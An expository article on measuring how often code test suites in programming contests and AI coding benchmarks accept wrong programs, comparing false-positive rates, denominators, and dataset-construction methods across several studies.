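# Measuring How Often Code Test Suites Accept Wrong Programs

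## What a false positive is, and the different rates that share the name

A test suite is a set of tests that decides whether a program counts as correct. Programming contests use test suites to rank entrants, and benchmarks use them to score language models. Developers also use them to train models to write code, rewarding programs that pass so that the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. In each case, the suite accepts a program only if it passes every test. A false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts because its tests check too little. Published false positive rates range from about 3% to 60%, partly because some suites are much weaker than others and partly because the rates have different denominators.

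A coding task has a statement, which describes what the program must do, and tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. In a contest, the statement also sets limits on time and memory, and the platform (an online judge) runs each submission on hidden official tests and returns a verdict. In tasks from real software, the statement is usually a bug report or feature request from a code repository, and the tests are the ones the developers wrote alongside their own change.

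*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a bad program passes a test suite. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes n multiplied by the depth of the tree. The expected depth of a randomly generated tree grows only with the logarithm of n, so the program finishes comfortably on random trees, and a suite of them accepts it. On a chain, where every node has a single child, the depth is n and the running time grows with n², so one long chain is enough to reject the program.

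If all the tests are valid, a correct program passes every one, so a single failure proves a program wrong. Passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the program behaves correctly on the tested inputs. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, reports that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. Adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, and a faulty test can lower it by rejecting correct programs. The drop therefore suggests that there were false positives but doesn't show how many.

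### The four outcomes, and where the truth comes from

To count false positives, researchers treat the test suite as a classifier that accepts or rejects each program, as *CodeContests+* (2025) and *AetherCode* (2025) both do. They then compare its results with separate labels for which programs are correct. This sorts the programs into four groups, by whether each is correct and whether the suite accepts it.

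| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Wrong program | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The labels on the rows must come from outside the suite. If a researcher calls a program correct because the suite accepted it, the false-positive cell is empty by definition, however weak the suite. Milder versions of this problem are common. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) built benchmarks for judging tests written by language models, and its correct answer to each problem is a solution that passes all the predefined tests. The versions based on the original HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, have on average 9.6 and 3.0 tests per problem. The extended versions have 764.1 and 108.5, and Ficek and colleagues regard them as the more reliable proxy. In both cases the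 scores measure agreement with the existing tests, so a new test that caught a bug in the "correct" solution would lose points. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) similarly labels programs by whether they pass a hidden suite, and warns that the suite can itself be incomplete or wrong.

Verdicts from online judges are better labels, since experts write the official tests, but they too record only which tests a program passed. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had AI coding agents write new tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder and ran them on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 of these as wrong, each on an input that the problem statement allows. A method that treats the official verdict as the truth will mishandle these programs. For example, CodeContests-O, a dataset that Xie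 and colleagues discuss, refines its tests against official verdicts, so when a new test exposes a wrong program that the judge had accepted, the procedure treats the test as faulty and changes it.

Researchers use four methods to collect programs labelled as wrong. They take submissions that an online judge rejected. They have language models write programs, then find the wrong ones by reading them or testing them further. They run stronger tests on programs that a suite has already accepted. For repairs to real software, they run the accepted patch and the developers' own fix (the reference patch) and compare their behaviour.

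Studies also differ on whether a slow program is wrong. He and colleagues count a program that exceeds the time limit as wrong, and such programs made up 30.0% of the wrong programs from the three language models they sampled and 14.9% of those from human contestants. Xie and colleagues leave time-limit failures out of their bug counts because nobody can now tell whether the problem's author meant to forbid the slow approach. The naive tree program would therefore count as a false positive in He and colleagues' study but not in Xie and colleagues'.

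### Three fractions

The false-positive rate, strictly speaking, is the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts:

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a study of faulty reward checkers, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong programs that a test suite accepts. *AetherCode* reports the complement, the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects.

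The wrong share among accepted programs keeps the numerator and changes the denominator:

wrong share among accepted programs = FP / (FP + TP)

This rate equals 1 minus precision, the measure He and colleagues report. It matters to someone who has an accepted program and wants to know how far to trust it.

The affected-problem rate counts problems instead of programs:

affected-problem rate = problems on which the suite accepts at least one wrong program found by the study / all problems in the study

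None of the three means much without the true positive rate, or recall, which is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, TP / (TP + FN). *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out that a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program and so look perfect against wrong ones. Ray found that an open-source validator accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, a false-positive rate of zero, but only because it could not parse any of them.

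The phrase "false positive rate" can refer to different fractions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) uses it for a manual check of one accepted solution on each of 50 problems that a model had solved, with a result of 60% for the benchmark APPS. That is the wrong share among accepted programs, and He and colleagues restate it as one. It is not an affected-problem rate, even though the check covers one program per problem. A problem counts as affected if any accepted program on it is wrong, so the affected-problem rate would be at least as high. Ray uses the same phrase for the share of wrong programs that are accepted. In one of Ray's experiments, a careless checker accepted all 20 candidate programs, of which 4 were correct and 16 wrong, so its false-positive rate was 100% and the wrong share among accepted programs was 80%.

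Some papers on software testing use the terms the other way round. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) calls a program that passes all the tests but still contains a bug a false negative. This convention treats a test as a bug detector, so a failed test is a positive result, a missed bug is a false negative, and a correct program that fails is a false positive. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* uses "false positive" in this sense, for an automated auditor that flags code which passes the hidden tests. Because usage varies, it is safer to identify a rate by its denominator than by its name.

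### The same suite on two different mixes

The denominators matter because the wrong share among accepted programs depends on what people feed to the suite. Take a suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Give it 200 correct and 800 wrong programs, and it accepts 190 of the correct and 40 of the wrong, so 40 of 230 accepted programs are wrong, or 17%. Now give it 800 correct and 200 wrong programs. It accepts 760 and 10, and the wrong share is 10 of 770, or 1.3%. The suite is the same and only the mix has changed. If w is the fraction of wrong programs in the pool, f the false-positive rate and t the true positive rate, then

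wrong share among accepted programs = f·w / (f·w + t·(1 − w))

The formula can also give the same result for very different suites. A far worse suite, one that accepts 95% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones, would accept 760 correct and 160 wrong programs from a pool of 800 correct and 200 wrong. The wrong share is again 17% (160 of 920). Without knowing the mix of correct and wrong programs in the pool, a reader can't tell whether a 17% wrong share came from a good suite or a nearly useless one.

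He et al. measured the effect on programs for 1,253 contest problems, using tests from the CodeContests dataset or tests that follow its recipe. Of the accepted programs, 48% were wrong when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, had written them, and 15% were wrong when GPT-4o had. The true positive rate hardly differed (86% and 89%). For the small model, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose from 7% on the easiest problems to 89% on the hardest, where it presumably wrote so few correct programs that even a modest number of false positives outnumbered them.

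The mix probably doesn't explain everything, though. A weaker model may also make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier for a given suite to catch. The false-positive rate describes a suite better because it doesn't depend on how many correct programs are in the pool, but it still depends on which wrong programs are there.

### Counting programs and counting problems

A study of many problems can pool all its programs and compute one fraction (a micro average), or compute a fraction for each problem and then average those (a macro average). For example, if problem A's test suite accepts 9 of 900 wrong programs and problem B's accepts 5 of 10, the pooled false-positive rate is 14 of 910, or 1.5%, while the macro average is 25.5%. The affected-problem rate is 100%, because both suites accept at least one wrong program. The pooled rate mostly reflects problem A because it weights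 every wrong program equally, whereas the macro average gives B's much weaker tests the same weight as A's.

The gap is nearly as wide in the AtCoder audit. The 589 wrong submissions were 2.9% of the accepted submissions that Xie and colleagues checked, but they came from 74 of the 106 problems, or 70%. The 2.9% is the relevant rate for judging whether a single accepted submission is correct. The 70% is more worrying for someone who plans to train a model on these problems, because training repeats each problem many times and one kind of wrong program that passes may be enough to mislead the model.

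The affected-problem rate has its own weakness because it rises as the search becomes more thorough. Checking more programs or using better tests can add affected problems but never remove one. Hort and Moonen cite a 2023 study of AtCoder by Liu and others that examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems, about 577 per problem, and found wrong ones on 43.1% of the problems. Xie and colleagues found a higher share even though they examined at most 200 solutions per problem. The two studies used different problems, but their tests are also a likely reason for the gap, since Liu's team generated tests at random and the agents designed theirs to break programs.

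Errors in a single problem can also distort a pooled count more than a count of affected problems. Early in the audit, faulty expected outputs on one problem produced 123 false alarms. Had Xie and colleagues not caught them, the pooled figure would have been 3.5% instead of 2.9%, while the number of affected problems would have changed by at most one.

### The reverse error

Suites also reject correct programs, which are the false negatives in the table. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example,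 a task from the code checker pylint asks for support for Python type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a valid solution that uses another name crashes at the import. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description leaves out. A task from the algebra library sympy, for instance, describes one defect, but its tests cover three.

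The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. If every other task were sound, the flawed ones would be about 16% of the 500. This selection also makes the audit poorly suited to finding false positives, which occur in tasks that models pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It listed overly strict tests, which reject correct work, separately from low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Low-coverage tests were the most common issue human reviewers identified for 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put low-coverage tests at 4.1%.

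False positives and false negatives can have the same cause. *AuraForge* (2026) examined 179 wrong verdicts of both types from security tests and traced several kinds of failure to tests written against one implementation. Such a test will reject other correct fixes if it requires the developers' own function name, and it will accept a patch that handles only the developers' one example if it checks nothing else.

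Tests that wrongly reject correct programs also make false positives harder to measure. When a new test rejects a program previously taken to be correct, either the program or the test is wrong. *CodeHacker* (2026) interprets a true positive rate well below 100% as a sign that its new tests exposed wrong programs in the original data. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) attributed a similar disagreement in CodeContests, where solutions listed as correct failed the tests on 35 of 122 problems, to faulty tests. Some accepted only one answer where the problem allows several, and others used inputs that the problem forbids, such as a zero where the statement promises a positive number. Which interpretation is right depends on the individual test, and checking can change the result substantially. Across their five agents, Xie and colleagues confirmed 906 accepted submissions as wrong and discarded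 another 1,094 because every input that broke them was invalid.

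## Rejected contest submissions as the pool of wrong programs

Programming contests produce programs already labelled correct or wrong. An online judge runs each submission on its tests in order, so a rejection often comes with a reason and the number of the failed test, as in "wrong answer on test 5". Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, keeps its submission logs online after the contest. Researchers can therefore download thousands of labelled programs, but not the judge's hidden tests. They can then write new tests, run them on these programs, and count how often the results match the judge's verdicts.

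### A score for each problem

*CodeContests+* did this at scale. It started from CodeContests, which contains tens of millions of submissions with verdicts and got most of its tests by mutation (changing existing test inputs). *CodeContests+* discarded these tests and had a language model write a generator and a validator for each problem. The generator produces inputs of a requested size and kind. The validator checks whether an input obeys the limits in the problem statement, and its error messages go back to the model, which revises the generator. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. Running the generator's commands once gives about 25 tests per problem, and running them five times with different random seeds gives about 98.

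To compare the old tests with the new ones, the team drew 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions for each problem, or as many as existed, and kept the problems that had at least 10 of each. That left 10,166 problems and 1.72 million submissions, about 169 per problem. Testing them on both sets took more than 300 million program runs. A problem qualified if its true positive rate and true negative rate were both at least 0.9. Compared with the original tests, almost twice as many problems qualified with the 98-test version, and over 80% more qualified with the 25-test version, which has a quarter as many tests as CodeContests. The team used the qualifying problems as a high-quality subset to train a model.

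A suite that accepts 10 of 100 wrong programs still meets the 0.9 threshold, so every problem in the high-quality subset could count as affected. A suite can also qualify by luck when it is measured on few submissions. Suppose a suite accepts 20% of the wrong programs that contestants write for a problem. It would reach a true negative rate of 0.9 less than 1% of the time if measured on 100 of them, but 38% of the time if measured on 10. The team used the same submissions to select the problems and to score them, so the measured rates of the qualifying problems will be somewhat too high.

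### Suites that reject everything

The team also ran the validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 0.79 million (67.1%) passed. The others break a rule in the problem statement. For example, one kind of problem asks for an ordering of a directed graph's nodes in which every edge points forward (a topological sort), and the graph is guaranteed to have no cycles. A careless change to a valid input can add a cycle. No correct answer then exists, so a correct program may crash or print something meaningless, and the suite rejects it.

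The 67.1% is an estimate because a language model wrote the validators. The team ran each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which catches many validators that are too strict, but it had no automatic way to catch validators that overlook a rule. The true share of valid tests may therefore be lower. Likewise, the 100% validity that the team reports for its own tests means only that they passed its validators.

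On over 4,000 problems, about two in five, the CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The team traced this to the same two faults that *Large Language Monkeys* had found on a smaller sample: invalid inputs, and tests that accept only one answer where several are correct. CodeContests has no custom checkers, which are programs that decide whether an output is acceptable on problems with several correct answers.

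The high true negative rate on these problems therefore did not show that the test suites could tell wrong programs from correct ones. If a suite accepts 5% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted program is no more likely to be correct than one picked at random from the pool.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) shows the same distortion in a comparison of whole datasets, using 13 accepted and 13 rejected human submissions for each of 7,538 problems. The original CodeContests tests accepted 7.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 46.3% of the correct ones. The tests in its repaired successor, *CodeContests+*, accepted 8.6% of the wrong programs and rejected 31.6% of the correct ones, so the original looks better on the false-positive rate alone. The four older datasets in the comparison rank in exactly the opposite order on the two measures, as one would expect if some of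 them were catching wrong programs with tests that also fail correct ones. *AutoCode*'s own tests did better on both measures, accepting 3.7% of the wrong programs and rejecting 14.1% of the correct ones.

### Tests graded by the programs that shaped them

Researchers can use wrong submissions to measure a finished test suite or to show a test writer what an unfinished suite misses. Using the same submissions for both makes the measurement circular.

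*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests using such feedback. A language model, GPT-5, writes a first set of tests for a problem. The researchers run these on known correct and known wrong submissions, then give the model a report of the wrong ones that passed and the correct ones that failed. The model looks for the cause and revises its test generator. The loop stops when the tests accept at least 95% of the correct programs and reject at least 90% of the wrong ones, or after three rounds. On the entire pool of about 11 million submissions, the finished tests averaged a true positive rate of 89.35% and a true negative rate of 90.30%, but that pool includes the submissions that guided the revisions.

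In this case the circularity probably did little harm. An earlier preprint of Cai and colleagues' paper gives the rates after each round, and the published figures match those from the second round. Before any feedback, the tests rejected 89.42% of the wrong submissions and accepted 86.04% of the correct ones. The feedback added about 0.9 points to the true negative rate and 3.3 points to the true positive rate. Even if the whole 0.9 points came from grading the tests on the same programs used for the feedback, the true negative rate would still be about 89%.

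*AetherCode* reports 100% on both rates, and the circularity matters much more there. The benchmark has 456 problems from the international and national olympiads in informatics and from university contests such as the ICPC. Its team collected over 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones for each problem. Automatically generated tests accepted some of the wrong solutions, so the team recruited 67 experienced competitors to write tests designed to fail the wrong solutions in the collection. The team required zero false positives on that collection, so the 100% true negative rate was a condition for finishing the work and is weak evidence of how the tests would treat wrong programs from outside the collection.

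For example, suppose contestants make five different mistakes on a problem, and the collected solutions contain three of them. Experts write one test for each of the three, and the suite scores 100%. If 30% of the next batch of wrong solutions make one of the other two mistakes, and the tests happen to miss both, the suite's false-positive rate on that batch is 30%.

A perfect score on a small pool would be weak evidence even without the circularity. If the experts' tests had rejected 20 wrong solutions the experts had never seen, the false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, since a suite with that rate would reject all 20 about one time in twenty. With 50 wrong solutions, it could be as high as 6%. Because some problems had fewer than 50 wrong solutions, the AetherCode team had reviewers who each held at least three ICPC gold medals check every problem's tests by hand.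 This audit is better evidence than the 100% score because reviewers can think of mistakes that don't appear in the collected solutions, but it doesn't produce a false-positive rate.

The usual remedy is to use some submissions to guide the test writing and hold back the rest to evaluate the finished tests. A random split would put near-copies of the same program on both sides, because contestants often change a line or two after a rejection and submit again. Splitting by contestant would be safer.

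### Easy and hard wrong programs

Researchers who hold programs back must still decide which mistakes belong in the pool. Yang, Kuang and colleagues sorted wrong submissions by difficulty in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025). Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, uses 500 problems from Codeforces contests held in 2024, with 200 rejected submissions for each. They kept only submissions that compile and pass basic tests. For each problem, they ordered the submissions by which official test each one failed first. The 40% that failed earliest are labeled easy, the next 30% medium, and the last 30% hard.

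The idea is that a program that passes thirty tests before failing has a subtler bug than one that fails on the second. This is reasonable but rough, because the order of the official tests depends on the problem setter. The levels are also relative to each problem, so a hard program for one problem may be easier to catch than an easy program for another. Yang and colleagues note that the index doesn't show what kind of mistake the program makes.

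They then gave 19 language models a problem and a wrong program and asked for one input that would make the program fail. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded on 52.7% of the easy programs, 42.5% of the medium ones and 33.2% of the hard ones, or 43.8% overall. Two strong human competitors, on a sample of 20 problems, succeeded on 95.0%, 92.5% and 91.8%. The model's overall figure depends on the 40/30/30 split of easy, medium and hard programs. It would have scored 50% with 80% easy and 10% hard programs, and 38% with 10% easy and 60% hard.

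The false-positive rate also depends on how the programs in the pool fail. Qwen3-32B broke 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow. The prompt asked for a small input written out in full, and slow programs generally fail only on large ones. Tests written this way will have a lower false-positive rate on a pool without slow programs.

Yang and colleagues also asked the models to write up to 20 inputs for a problem without seeing any wrong program. Qwen3-32B's 20 inputs together caught 95.7% of the wrong submissions, and the human experts' inputs caught 97.2%. This gap is much smaller than the roughly 50-point gap when they had to break a particular program. That is probably partly because twenty tries are easier than one, and partly because almost any varied set of tests would catch much of the pool.

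### How duplicates inflate a score

Luo, Huang and colleagues tried to remove this padding in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025). They gathered contest problems for which they had the official tests and every wrong program's result on each test. For each problem, they built a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Two programs with the same row fail the same tests, so they probably contain the same mistake.

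Here is a small made-up example with ten wrong programs and four official tests:

| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A7 (off-by-one error) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (integer overflow) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C (array too small) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D (off-by-one error and overflow) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a new suite has only small inputs. It catches the off-by-one error but misses the overflow and the short array. It rejects A1 to A7 and D, which is 8 of the 10 programs, so its false-positive rate is 20%. If the pool had contained 100 copies of A, the suite would have rejected 101 of 103 programs and its rate would have been 2%, although it would still have missed two of the three mistakes.

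The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows such that none is a combination of the others. In the example, A2 to A7 repeat A1, and D is the sum of A1 and B. The rank is therefore 3, and the rows A1, B and C are enough to produce the others. On those three programs, the suite's false-positive rate is 67%.

Other sets of three rows would also work, but the choice affects the rate. On A1, C and D, the same suite would have a rate of 33%. Luo and colleagues choose the set whose members overlap least. The overlap between two programs is the number of tests that both fail, divided by the number that at least one of them fails (the Jaccard similarity). A1 and D have an overlap of two thirds, while A1, B and C do not overlap at all, so the method picks A1, B and C. On real data, finding the best set exactly takes too much computation, so their algorithm, WrongSelect, starts from many random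 sets and swaps programs in and out as long as doing so reduces the overlap.

Before this step, they also dropped programs that fail more than 80% of the official tests, because even a mediocre suite would catch them. They dropped problems with a test that every wrong program fails, because that test alone would earn a perfect score. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, contains 9,347 of the original 554,056 wrong programs, covering 877 problems.

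They then had 13 language models write tests by five methods. The best combination, Claude 4 with the test-writing method of He and colleagues, rejected 62.96% of the wrong programs in TC-Bench, a false-positive rate of 37%. Most combinations did much worse. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

The clearest evidence of inflation comes from Luo and colleagues' comparison of different pools on 100 problems. One method, in which Claude 4 writes programs that generate random inputs and edge cases, rejected nearly 100% of the wrong programs in the full pool but just over 50% of those in TC-Bench. A random sample of 20 wrong programs per problem gave about the same scores as the full pool, because random sampling leaves the common mistakes just as common.

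One case shows how the full pool of wrong programs can hide a gap in the tests. The problem asks for the smallest and largest value in every stretch of K consecutive numbers, in a list of up to a million. WrongSelect reduced the problem's 96 wrong programs to 8, and forty generated tests caught six of those 8. The other two reserve too little memory, and they fail only when K and the list's length are both close to a million and the numbers rise or fall steadily. The generated tests included long lists, but their numbers were in random order.

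The 37% is not the share of contestants' wrong programs that these suites would accept, because TC-Bench gives each distinct pattern of failure the same weight, however rare it is. The full pool reflects how often contestants make each mistake, so it is a better guide to how a suite will handle their future submissions. TC-Bench also counts two different bugs as one pattern if they fail the same official tests. Luo and colleagues tied the number of tests to the rank, which averages about 11 per problem. When they allowed up to five times as many tests, the scores rose by diminishing amounts.

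### What the pool leaves out

Rejected submissions are a useful source of wrong programs because their errors come from people trying to solve the problem. There are hundreds per problem, and labeling them takes no work beyond running them. The same archive contains accepted submissions, so a study can also easily measure the true positive rate and notice when a suite rejects everything.

But the rates depend heavily on how researchers prepare the archive. Zhou and colleagues found that the original CodeContests tests accept 54% of correct programs and 7.7% of wrong ones. Cai and colleagues found 85% and 18.5% for the same tests. The two groups used different selections of problems and submissions. Cai and colleagues also removed programs that do not compile or that crash on the sample inputs, which cut the average number of wrong submissions per problem from 734 to 594. Any suite rejects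 such programs, so leaving them in raises the true negative rate. If Cai and colleagues had kept those 140 programs per problem, the true negative rate of their own finished tests would have been about 92% instead of 90.3%. Custom checkers may account for part of the gap on correct programs, since Cai and colleagues found that checkers raised the true positive rate on every dataset they tested.

Labels also may not hold on another machine, because a judge's verdict depends on its hardware and time limits. Luo and colleagues found that slow but correct submissions timed out on difficult valid tests, so they kept only fast correct programs. A program rejected for being slow may also finish in time on a faster machine and then count as a false positive even though the tests are sound. Some labels are wrong because the judge made an error, as with the accepted AtCoder submissions that Xie and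 colleagues showed to be wrong.

The archive also records the mistakes of particular people at a particular time. CodeContests dates from 2022, so its wrong programs were written that year or earlier. TestCase-Eval covers only 2024, and TC-Bench keeps only C++ programs that gave wrong answers. A language model may make errors that contestants rarely make, and testing a suite on human submissions cannot show how well it would catch those errors.

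## Wrong programs produced by models

To find out which errors models make, researchers can have models write programs for the same tasks. Programs in a contest archive come with verdicts, but newly written ones don't, so someone has to check whether they are correct. Early studies had people read the programs, and later ones sent them to a real judge. Other researchers start with a correct program and break it, so it is labeled wrong from the start.

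### Reading accepted programs by hand

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, solves contest problems by writing a huge number of programs and submitting at most ten. Passing the tests measures progress only if the tests are good, because a program that passes by luck looks the same as a correct one. In 2022 the team randomly chose 50 of the problems that a small version of the model had solved in each dataset, and read one accepted program per problem.

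| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | no time limits |
| CodeContests, before added tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

Like the 60% for APPS quoted earlier, all of these figures are the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The strict false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that are accepted, would be tiny. Suppose that 50 of a million samples for one problem pass every test and 31 of those are wrong. Then 62% of the accepted programs are wrong, but the suite accepted only 31 of about a million wrong programs, or 0.003%. The example tests printed in the problem statement are enough to reject about 99% of the samples.

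The drop from 62% to 4% came from adding tests and from removing problems with inadequate tests. Codeforces doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the tests the team could download were mostly short. The team made more by changing existing inputs (for example, adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters) and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it. It also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all expected the same output, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. The published figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

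Fifty programs is also a small sample. The 4% is two programs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%, and the 62% is 31 programs, with an interval of 48% to 74%. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the 4% is only a rough estimate of how many accepted programs were wrong.

The last column of the table matters more to anyone who wants fast programs. Among accepted programs, the share that gave wrong answers fell by 58 percentage points, but the share that were correct but too slow rose from 26% to 42%. The added tests probably did little to catch slow programs, because changing a short input usually gives another short input. If slow programs count as wrong, 46% of accepted programs in the final dataset are wrong, with an interval of 33% to 60%.

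The datasets are hard to compare because their sampling budgets ranged from 200 programs per problem on HumanEval to 1,000,000 on CodeContests. The AlphaCode team notes that smaller budgets and simpler problems tend to lower the false positive rate. Budget matters because a problem counts as solved if any sample passes. For example, a model might solve one problem correctly once in 50 tries. It might never solve a harder one, but one program in 100,000 passes the tests by luck. With 200 samples, the model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 0.2% chance of appearing to solve the second. With a million samples, both almost certainly count as solved, and every accepted program for the second is wrong. A larger budget adds problems like the second to the solved problems from which the team draws its 50. With the CodeContests budget, APPS and HumanEval would probably have had higher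 rates. The two CodeContests rows share a budget, so comparing them is sounder.

A reader can miss a subtle bug, so these figures are more likely to be too low than too high. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) used a more careful procedure on 212 code changes from open-source projects. The researchers compared each model-written change with the human one and traced the model's code by hand on inputs that trigger the original bug. GPT-4o's code passed 124 of the 143 test suites they ran on it, but the inspection showed that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

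### Labels from the real judge

He and colleagues, who built their tests to provide a reward for training models, used official contest tests instead of a human reader to decide whether programs were correct. They had three models each write ten programs for each of the 1,253 contest problems mentioned earlier, 37,590 programs in all. AtCoder used to publish its official tests, and a partial archive survives, so they ran the programs for 653 problems on the archived tests. Codeforces keeps its tests hidden, so for the other 600 problems they submitted the programs to the site and recorded the verdicts. For comparison, they took ten human submissions, with their existing verdicts, for each of 800 Codeforces problems.

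The table shows the precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) of tests made by the CodeContests method. CodeContests contains almost no AtCoder problems, so He and colleagues reimplemented its method for those problems.

| Who wrote the programs | Easiest problems | Level 2 | Level 3 | Hardest problems | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% | 51.6% |
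| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 90.0% | 76.5% | 56.4% | 24.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 57.7% | 84.7% |
| Human contestants (other problems) | 94.2% | 87.5% | 73.1% | 56.8% | 77.9% |

The mean weights the four levels equally. Most programs that pass are probably for easy problems, so precision over all accepted programs would be higher than the mean, especially for the small models.

The Codeforces precision figures also have a sampling problem. Submitting every program would have taken too long, so the team submitted 5% of programs on problems where the three suites it was comparing agreed and 50% where they conflicted. It then computed precision from all the submissions together, and reports no correction for the different sampling rates in its protocol. Suppose a suite accepts 900 programs on which all three suites agree, 18 of them wrong, and 100 on which they conflict, 50 of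 them wrong. The true wrong share is 6.8%, but submitting 45 of the first group and 50 of the second would find about 26 wrong programs among 95, or 27%. The AtCoder figures avoid this problem because the team could run every program on the official tests. Mean precision for the three models was 56.4%, 65.7% and 84.3% on AtCoder, against 45.0%, 56.0% and 85.0% on Codeforces. The models rank the same on both sites, but the absolute figures for Codeforces are less certain.

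### The mix of programs and the kind of mistake

The gap between 51.6% and 84.7% could come from the mix of correct and wrong programs or from the kind of mistakes each model makes.

Precision and recall can't settle this on their own. The earlier formula for the wrong share, where f is the false-positive rate, t the true positive rate and w the wrong fraction of the pool, can be rearranged to

wrong accepted / correct accepted = (f / t) × (w / (1 − w))

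For the 7B model this ratio is about 0.94, and for GPT-4o it is 0.18. Since t is nearly the same for both, f × w / (1 − w) must be about five times as large for the 7B model. A suite that accepts 20% of wrong programs from either model would produce this gap if 80% of the 7B model's programs and 45% of GPT-4o's were wrong. But if half of each model's programs were wrong, the false-positive rate would need to be about 80% for the 7B model and 16% for GPT-4o. The first explanation is more natural, but the table is consistent with both.

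He and colleagues attribute part of the difference to slow programs, which were about twice as common among the models' wrong programs as among the contestants'. But even if the tests accepted every slow program and rejected every other wrong one, the models' false-positive rate would be only about twice the contestants'. On Codeforces, f × w / (1 − w) is about four times as large for the 7B model as for humans, so the rest must come from the mix, other differences in the mistakes, or the different problems.

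A cleaner approach is to run two suites on the same programs. If C is the number of correct programs in the pool, p the suite's precision and t its true positive rate, then

wrong programs accepted = C × t × (1 − p) / p

C is the same for both suites, so dividing one count by the other cancels it and gives the ratio of their false-positive rates, whatever the mix. The next table applies this to the published Codeforces figures. Each entry is the number of wrong programs that the original CodeContests tests accept for every one that He and colleagues' tests accept.

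| Problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o | Human contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Level 2 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Level 3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Hardest | 14 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The new tests are far stricter than the old ones on the small model's programs but no stricter on human submissions, where they let slightly more wrong programs through at three of the four levels. Their precision on human submissions is still slightly higher because they accept more of the contestants' correct programs (93% against 86%). The sampling of submissions exaggerates the differences between suites in the first two columns, but it can't fully explain them, because on AtCoder, where it plays no part, the ratio for the 7B model ranges from 2.5 to 16. The kind of mistake therefore matters too. A comparison based only on contestants' submissions would not show that the new suite catches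 many more of a 7B model's wrong programs.

One program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B makes the kind of mistake that some suites catch and others miss, and it has the same weakness as the naive tree program described earlier. The problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes up. The program tries a walk from every square. With random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program exceeds the time limit only when the heights fall steadily. He et al. prompt a model to describe naive solutions like this one and then write inputs that defeat them. In a separate comparison on 163 programs by GPT-4o, these tests caught all 36 slow programs. Tests by SymPrompt, which aims to execute as many paths through the code as possible, caught none. For one problem that allows 100,000 nodes, SymPrompt's largest test had 8 nodes.

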